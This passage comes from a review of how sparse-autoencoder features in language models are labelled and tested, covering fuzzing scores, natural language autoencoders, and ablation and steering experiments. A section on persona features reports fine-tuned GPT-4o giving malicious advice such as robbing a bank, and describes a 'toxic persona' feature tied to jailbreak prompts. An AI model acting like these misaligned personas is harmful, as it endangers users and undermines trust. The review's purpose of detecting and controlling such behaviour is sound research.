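The two results can be reconciled. Bricken and colleagues used a model with one layer, and Heap and colleagues also found a clearer gap between trained and random networks in their smallest models. Features from the random networks tended to fire on only one or a few tokens. Such a feature is easy to label, for example as "the word file", and the label passes fuzzing because it is correct. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but those in the random networks did not. Fuzzing scores don't reflect that difference, because they measure only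 how well a label fits a feature, however trivial the feature is.

### Bad labels and bad features

A low score might mean that the language model missed a pattern, or that there was no pattern to find. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a tool for telling these apart and tried it on all 16,384 features of an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B. Three language models had each written a label for every feature. Three interpretability researchers then independently sorted the features into five categories:

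| Category | What is wrong | Features, by expert |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | Nothing: the labels fit the examples | 7,319–8,403 |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | 7,123–7,613 |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix | 70–1,187 |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic, domain or tone | 243–731 |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 18–57 |

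By this count, roughly half the features have good labels, and most of the failures come from the features themselves, so a better labelling model would not help with those.

The exact numbers are unreliable because each expert sorted only 85 to 106 features by hand into final categories, and a classifier extended those judgments to the rest, often badly. The hand-sorted features show the same pattern, however. Among those with inadequate labels, the experts called 16 of 21, 20 of 29 and 25 of 31 noisy. "Noisy" may be too harsh for some of them, because the experts looked only at what makes a feature fire. For example, EleutherAI describes a feature that fires on miscellaneous function words and punctuation but makes "her" and "she" more likely as next tokens. Kim and colleagues accept that features like this may need a category of their own.

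Automated scores were a poor way to identify noisy features. When Kim and colleagues sorted features by score thresholds alone, they misclassified 58 percent of the noisy features in their reference set as well explained. Scores for individual features can't reveal incoherent splitting, a category that extends the idea of absorption. For example, one expert found a feature that fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own accurately labelled feature.

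### Labels from the vector itself

All these methods start from text on which a feature fires. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the feature's direction instead. It adds the direction to a language model's activations while the model processes a fixed request for an explanation, and fine-tunes the later layers to produce the right label. The training set contained up to 48,000 Neuronpedia labels that another language model had rated reliable.

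The best version, based on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, produced labels that agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52.3 percent of 1,000 features it hadn't seen in training. Agreement was 56.1 and 80.5 percent on two test sets with stricter quality requirements, and below 3 percent without the fine-tuning. The method therefore recovers a good deal of a label from the direction alone. It worked on a second autoencoder for the same layer without retraining.

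A label that matches Neuronpedia's can still be wrong, because Neuronpedia's labels are themselves guesses from top-activating examples, and the model learned from labels of the same kind. Some of the labels that differ may be improvements. For one feature, Neuronpedia has "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the new method gave "forever", which was the token with the highest activation in every top example. Meng and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how often the new labels are better.

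Natural language autoencoders, which Neuronpedia now features prominently, describe activations without a dictionary of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed them at Anthropic and presented them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of a language model turns a whole activation vector into a few paragraphs of text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the vector from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The text describes everything in the vector at one token, whereas a label describes one feature across many tokens.

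The two copies are first trained on summaries of the text leading up to each token, after which they explain 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations. Further training raises this to 60 to 80 percent. The descriptions helped researchers investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. They suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. However, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the method generates hundreds of tokens for every activation, which takes too much compute to cover each token of a long transcript.

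The descriptions also contain false statements. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a specific source that wasn't in the passage. Reconstruction improved during training, but the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat. Deleting a true claim tended to damage the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust broad themes more than details, and trust a claim more when it recurs across several neighbouring tokens. They established these rules of thumb using claims about the input, which can be checked against the text. They have no comparable way to check claims about the model's reasoning.

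## Labels tested by removing or amplifying a feature

Researchers can also test whether a label written from a feature's inputs predicts the feature's effects on the model's output. The autoencoder's training uses no information about those effects, so a label that predicts them is evidence about the model and not only about its data.

### Logit weights, ablation and steering

Bricken and colleagues measured effects in three ways. For the first, they multiplied a feature's direction by the model's output weights to get logit weights. Each logit weight is the change in one token's score per unit of activation. If the activation is 5 and the logit weight is 0.4, the score rises by 2. When the model converts its scores into probabilities, the token becomes e² (about 7.4) times as likely as before, relative to a token that the feature doesn't affect.

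Their model has one layer, so the logit weights capture nearly all of a feature's effect. In a deeper model, logit weights omit the effects a feature has through later layers. Logit weights can mislead even in a small model, because the feature's effect may be too weak to matter, or the feature may fire only where other features have already made the same tokens very unlikely.

Ablation measures how removing a feature changes the model's predictions on real text. Researchers run the model up to the feature's layer, subtract the feature's contribution fᵢ(x)dᵢ from the activation vector, and finish the forward pass. If the probability of the correct next token falls, the feature was helping to predict it.

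Steering holds a feature at a chosen value, even on text where it would normally be inactive. Bricken and colleagues prompted their model with the numbers from 1 to 10 while holding the Arabic-script feature at its highest observed value. The model continued in Arabic script.

### The DNA feature

Feature A/1/2937 fires on long strings of the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for the nucleotides in DNA. Its highest logit weights are all for nucleotide strings such as "AGT" and "GCC", so it directly promotes the same kind of text it fires on.

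The DNA feature fired on the apostrophe and hyphen in "5'-TCT", where "5'-" marks one end of a DNA strand and is not part of the sequence. When Bricken and colleagues ablated the feature, the model became worse at predicting the letters that followed. The feature had fired there because DNA was about to come next. Someone checking only whether the highlighted text was DNA would have counted this activation as a false positive.

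To test labels on a larger scale, the researchers gave Claude the labels it had written from activations and asked which tokens each feature should make more likely. Half the tokens had high logit weights and half were random. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, where chance is 50 percent. These scores are what we would expect if Claude knew the answer in about half of the cases for features and a sixth for neurons, and guessed in the rest. Labels based on inputs therefore help predict which tokens a feature makes more likely, but far from perfectly.

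### The code-error feature

Templeton and colleagues ran a longer series of tests on one feature of Claude 3 Sonnet, 1M/1013764. They started with a short Python function that adds two numbers but misspells the variable "right" as "rihgt". The feature fired almost continuously once the misspelling appeared. It also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it wasn't specific to Python. It didn't fire on "turn rihgt" in English directions, so it wasn't a general typo detector. It did fire on division by zero and on invalid input to a function, which showed that it wasn't limited to typos in code. The researchers interpreted the feature as representing a broad variety of errors in code, though they suspect that many other features represent particular kinds of error.

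These tests show only what the feature responds to. To test its effects, the researchers gave the model correct code and held the feature at 3 times its maximum observed activation. The model produced a false error message. When they gave it the code with the misspelt variable and held the feature at −5 times its maximum, the model produced 3, the answer the code would have given without the bug.

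The researchers also added an extra prompt symbol, which signals a new line of code, and again held the feature at −5 times its maximum. The model then rewrote the function with the spelling corrected. This result depended on the exact prompt, but it suggests that the feature is linked to the bug itself and not just to the error message that usually follows. The two earlier results are weaker evidence of that link, because a feature that only made error messages more likely could explain both.

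Another feature fires on functions that perform addition. When researchers held it at 5 times its maximum activation while the model read a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum.

### Values outside the normal range

In the best-known steering experiment, researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at 10 times the highest value seen in their data, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. One objection is that such a large change might cause later layers to behave in ways that the feature never causes in ordinary use. Negative values are even more unusual, because a feature's activation normally can't fall below zero.

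The results are too specific to dismiss as general disruption, which wouldn't be expected to turn a multiplication into an addition. Templeton and colleagues also steered the model along directions built by subtracting its activations on one set of prompts from those on another. This usually didn't have the expected effect, even where steering with a feature did, so a large push in a roughly relevant direction isn't enough to produce the effect. But steering with a feature at 10 times its maximum activation shows what the feature can make the model do, not how much it contributes to an ordinary answer.

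Ablation is better suited to that question, because a feature's value is usually zero. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five features whose removal most reduced the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The California feature was the 97th most active on the prompt, and three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects. When the researchers asked about the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, ablating the California feature had little effect. They call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows that strong activation doesn't guarantee a large effect.

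### Conflicts between inputs and effects

Templeton and colleagues warned that a feature's effects might differ from what its activations suggest, although they had seen no evidence of this. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* had already found weak links between labels and effects in GPT-2 XL's neurons. It used prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", which the model completes correctly. If a group of neurons carries the year, giving them the values they have when the prompt says 2000 should make the model answer 2001 instead of 2024.

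Huang and colleagues made such swaps with groups of neurons whose OpenAI labels matched the concept. On most tasks, these groups had about as much effect as randomly chosen groups. Groups chosen because their activations closely tracked the concept had a much larger effect, so the model did have neurons that carried the concept, but the labels were a poor way to find them. Swapping a single neuron never reliably changed the answer, so labelling neurons one at a time may be part of the problem.

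A feature's inputs and effects can also differ but still be related. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires on text about competition in business and finance and makes the model more likely to write about war. Together, the input and effect suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither suggests alone.

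The researchers had a language model write labels from top-activating examples, from logit weights, or from the tokens whose scores changed most when they amplified the feature. A second language model then read each label with three sets of generated text and tried to pick the set produced by steering the labelled feature. The other two sets came from steering random features, with the strength set so that each feature changed the model's predictions by a similar amount. For one group of Gemma 2 2B features, the second model chose correctly 49 percent of the time with labels from top-activating examples and 57 percent with labels from logit weights, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Labels from top-activating examples were generally better for predicting which inputs activate a feature. Combining the kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests.

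Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features, using only labels that had passed both tests:

| Relation between the labels | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that fit together | 23% |
| The output label is more general | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

For one feature, the input label was about political events and the output label was about days, weeks and months. Both labels had passed their tests, so such differences aren't simply labelling errors.

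Output labels can also help researchers find inputs that activate a feature. Some Gemma features had never fired in Neuronpedia's data. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts from the tokens these features most affected and from the resulting labels. The prompts activated 62 percent of these features in autoencoders trained on the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output), but only 9 percent in autoencoders trained on the outputs of individual layers' neurons.

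A feature's effect may not involve recognisable words. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, call labels based on activations correlational and start from the weights instead. They use the encoder weights to identify which input tokens turn a feature on, and the feature's direction to identify which output tokens it promotes. In Llama 3.1 8B, the clearest matches were with input tokens in early layers and with output tokens in late layers.

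In Gemma 2 9B, about 26 percent of features promoted a coherent group of tokens, though that share depends on the thresholds chosen. Liu and Deng confirmed the predicted effects by ablation in both models. In 88 to 100 percent of pairs, removing such a feature changed its associated token's score more than removing a comparison feature did.

Liu and Deng also found features that affect attention, which lets a model draw on earlier tokens while processing the current one. Some change which earlier tokens the model draws on, and others change how much it later draws on the token where they fire. Ablating a feature of the first kind typically altered attention at least 43 times as much as ablating a comparison feature. A list of promoted tokens or a description of the surrounding text would not reveal this role.

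### Choosing features that steer as labelled

Sometimes a label seems to fail only because the reader expects the wrong effect. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature that fires on the word "primary". Strongly amplifying it made the model mostly repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The label correctly describes what the feature represents, but not the word that comes next. Another feature had no such match with its inputs, but its highest logit weights were for forms of "hair", and moderate steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

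Arad and colleagues distinguish input features, which capture patterns in the model's input, from output features, which have an interpretable effect on its output. In their sample from two Gemma 2 models, few features scored highly as both. To find output features, they amplified each feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how likely the model became to output the tokens with the feature's highest logit weights. This takes only one run of the model per feature.

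Arad and colleagues then applied the test to AxBench, a benchmark on which autoencoder features had steered poorly. Keeping only features that passed gave average scores of 0.55 and 0.47 at two layers, roughly three times the published 0.19 and 0.14. However, their own repeat of the experiment without selection had already scored 0.29 and 0.39, so selection improved the score by 86 percent at the first layer and 21 percent at the second. The higher averages also leave out the concepts whose features failed the test. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 at both layers.

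*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several steering methods and tasks, choosing the features whose activations correlated best with a behaviour was not the best way to steer towards it.

A failed steering test doesn't always count against a label, because the steering may have been too weak. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), 2.7 percent of features at one layer of a 9-billion-parameter model did not respond within the tested range of strengths, compared with 46 percent at a later layer. The researchers had already discarded features that barely affected the output.

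### Steering against social bias

Even when steering a feature has the expected effect, it may also change something else. Encouraged by the Golden Gate Bridge experiment and others like it, Anthropic tested whether steering could reduce social bias, using 29 features related to such bias (*Evaluating feature steering*, 2024). According to a summary, *Evaluation Feature Steering in LLMs*, steering sometimes had off-target effects, though a neutrality feature reduced bias on nine social dimensions without making the text worse.

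*Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) describes a test of a feature labeled "Gender bias awareness", using a prompt that asked Claude to complete a sentence about a nurse. Without steering, the suggested completions included both "she" and "he". We can't tell from the label alone what amplifying the feature should do. Greater awareness of bias might make the model avoid stereotypes, but a feature that fires on discussions of bias might also make the model mention gender more often.

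A lower bias score can also hide side effects. In 2025, *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compared steering in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype.

### OpenAI's persona features

OpenAI researchers have also found features by their effects first and labelled them afterwards. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code or incorrect car-maintenance advice. The resulting models also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, when asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

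From an autoencoder with 2.1 million features, the researchers kept the 1,000 whose average activation on 44 test questions rose most after fine-tuning. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each one and selected the ten that produced the most misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to 10 percent or less. The limit on incoherent answers partly addresses the worry about extreme settings. Steering the fine-tuned models away from these features reduced their misalignment.

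Wang and colleagues interpreted the ten features only afterward, using top-activating passages, explanations by OpenAI's o3, and the tokens that each feature most strongly promotes. Feature #10, numbered by its rank in activation increase, had the strongest effect. Its top passages were mostly toxic speech by morally questionable characters. It also activated on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), especially those that told the model to adopt a persona. Steering with it produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. Wang and colleagues based the label "toxic persona" on all of this evidence.

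For some of the other features, the inputs gave little hint of the effect. For example, #401 was described only as "mixed-genre textual corpus". The effects also differed among the ten features. Amplifying the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while amplifying a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. A single label such as "misalignment" would have hidden these differences. However, the method relied on knowing the bad behaviour in advance and having a model that could grade it.

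Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They found that fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering with a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. Steering could also bring misaligned models close to their original rate of misaligned answers. They then searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination, which fits the persona labels.

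### Labels for groups of features

Researchers also give one label to several features at once. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced a method for tracing how features affect one another as a model responds to a prompt. The method replaces parts of the model with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them, then draws the connections between features as an attribution graph. Because even a short prompt can involve thousands of features, researchers usually sort related ones into groups called supernodes and label each group by hand. In the Kobe Bryant example, several features related to California might form one group. Its label would depend on what each feature means and on the researchers' judgment that the features play the same role.

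*LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* (2026) automates this slow step by giving the features' descriptions to a language model, which sorts the features into groups. In automated tests, these groups were as interpretable as those made by people. On questions about capitals that required an intermediate step, the method found a group for that step in 97 of 100 prompts. Mistakes in the existing descriptions can carry over to the groups.

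*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2026) notes that researchers often don't check feature descriptions by intervening on the model. The paper instead groups features by how they respond to a few prompts written to test particular concepts. This gives more focused evidence about when the features fire, but researchers would still need to ablate or steer a group in the original model to test whether it has the effect its label implies.
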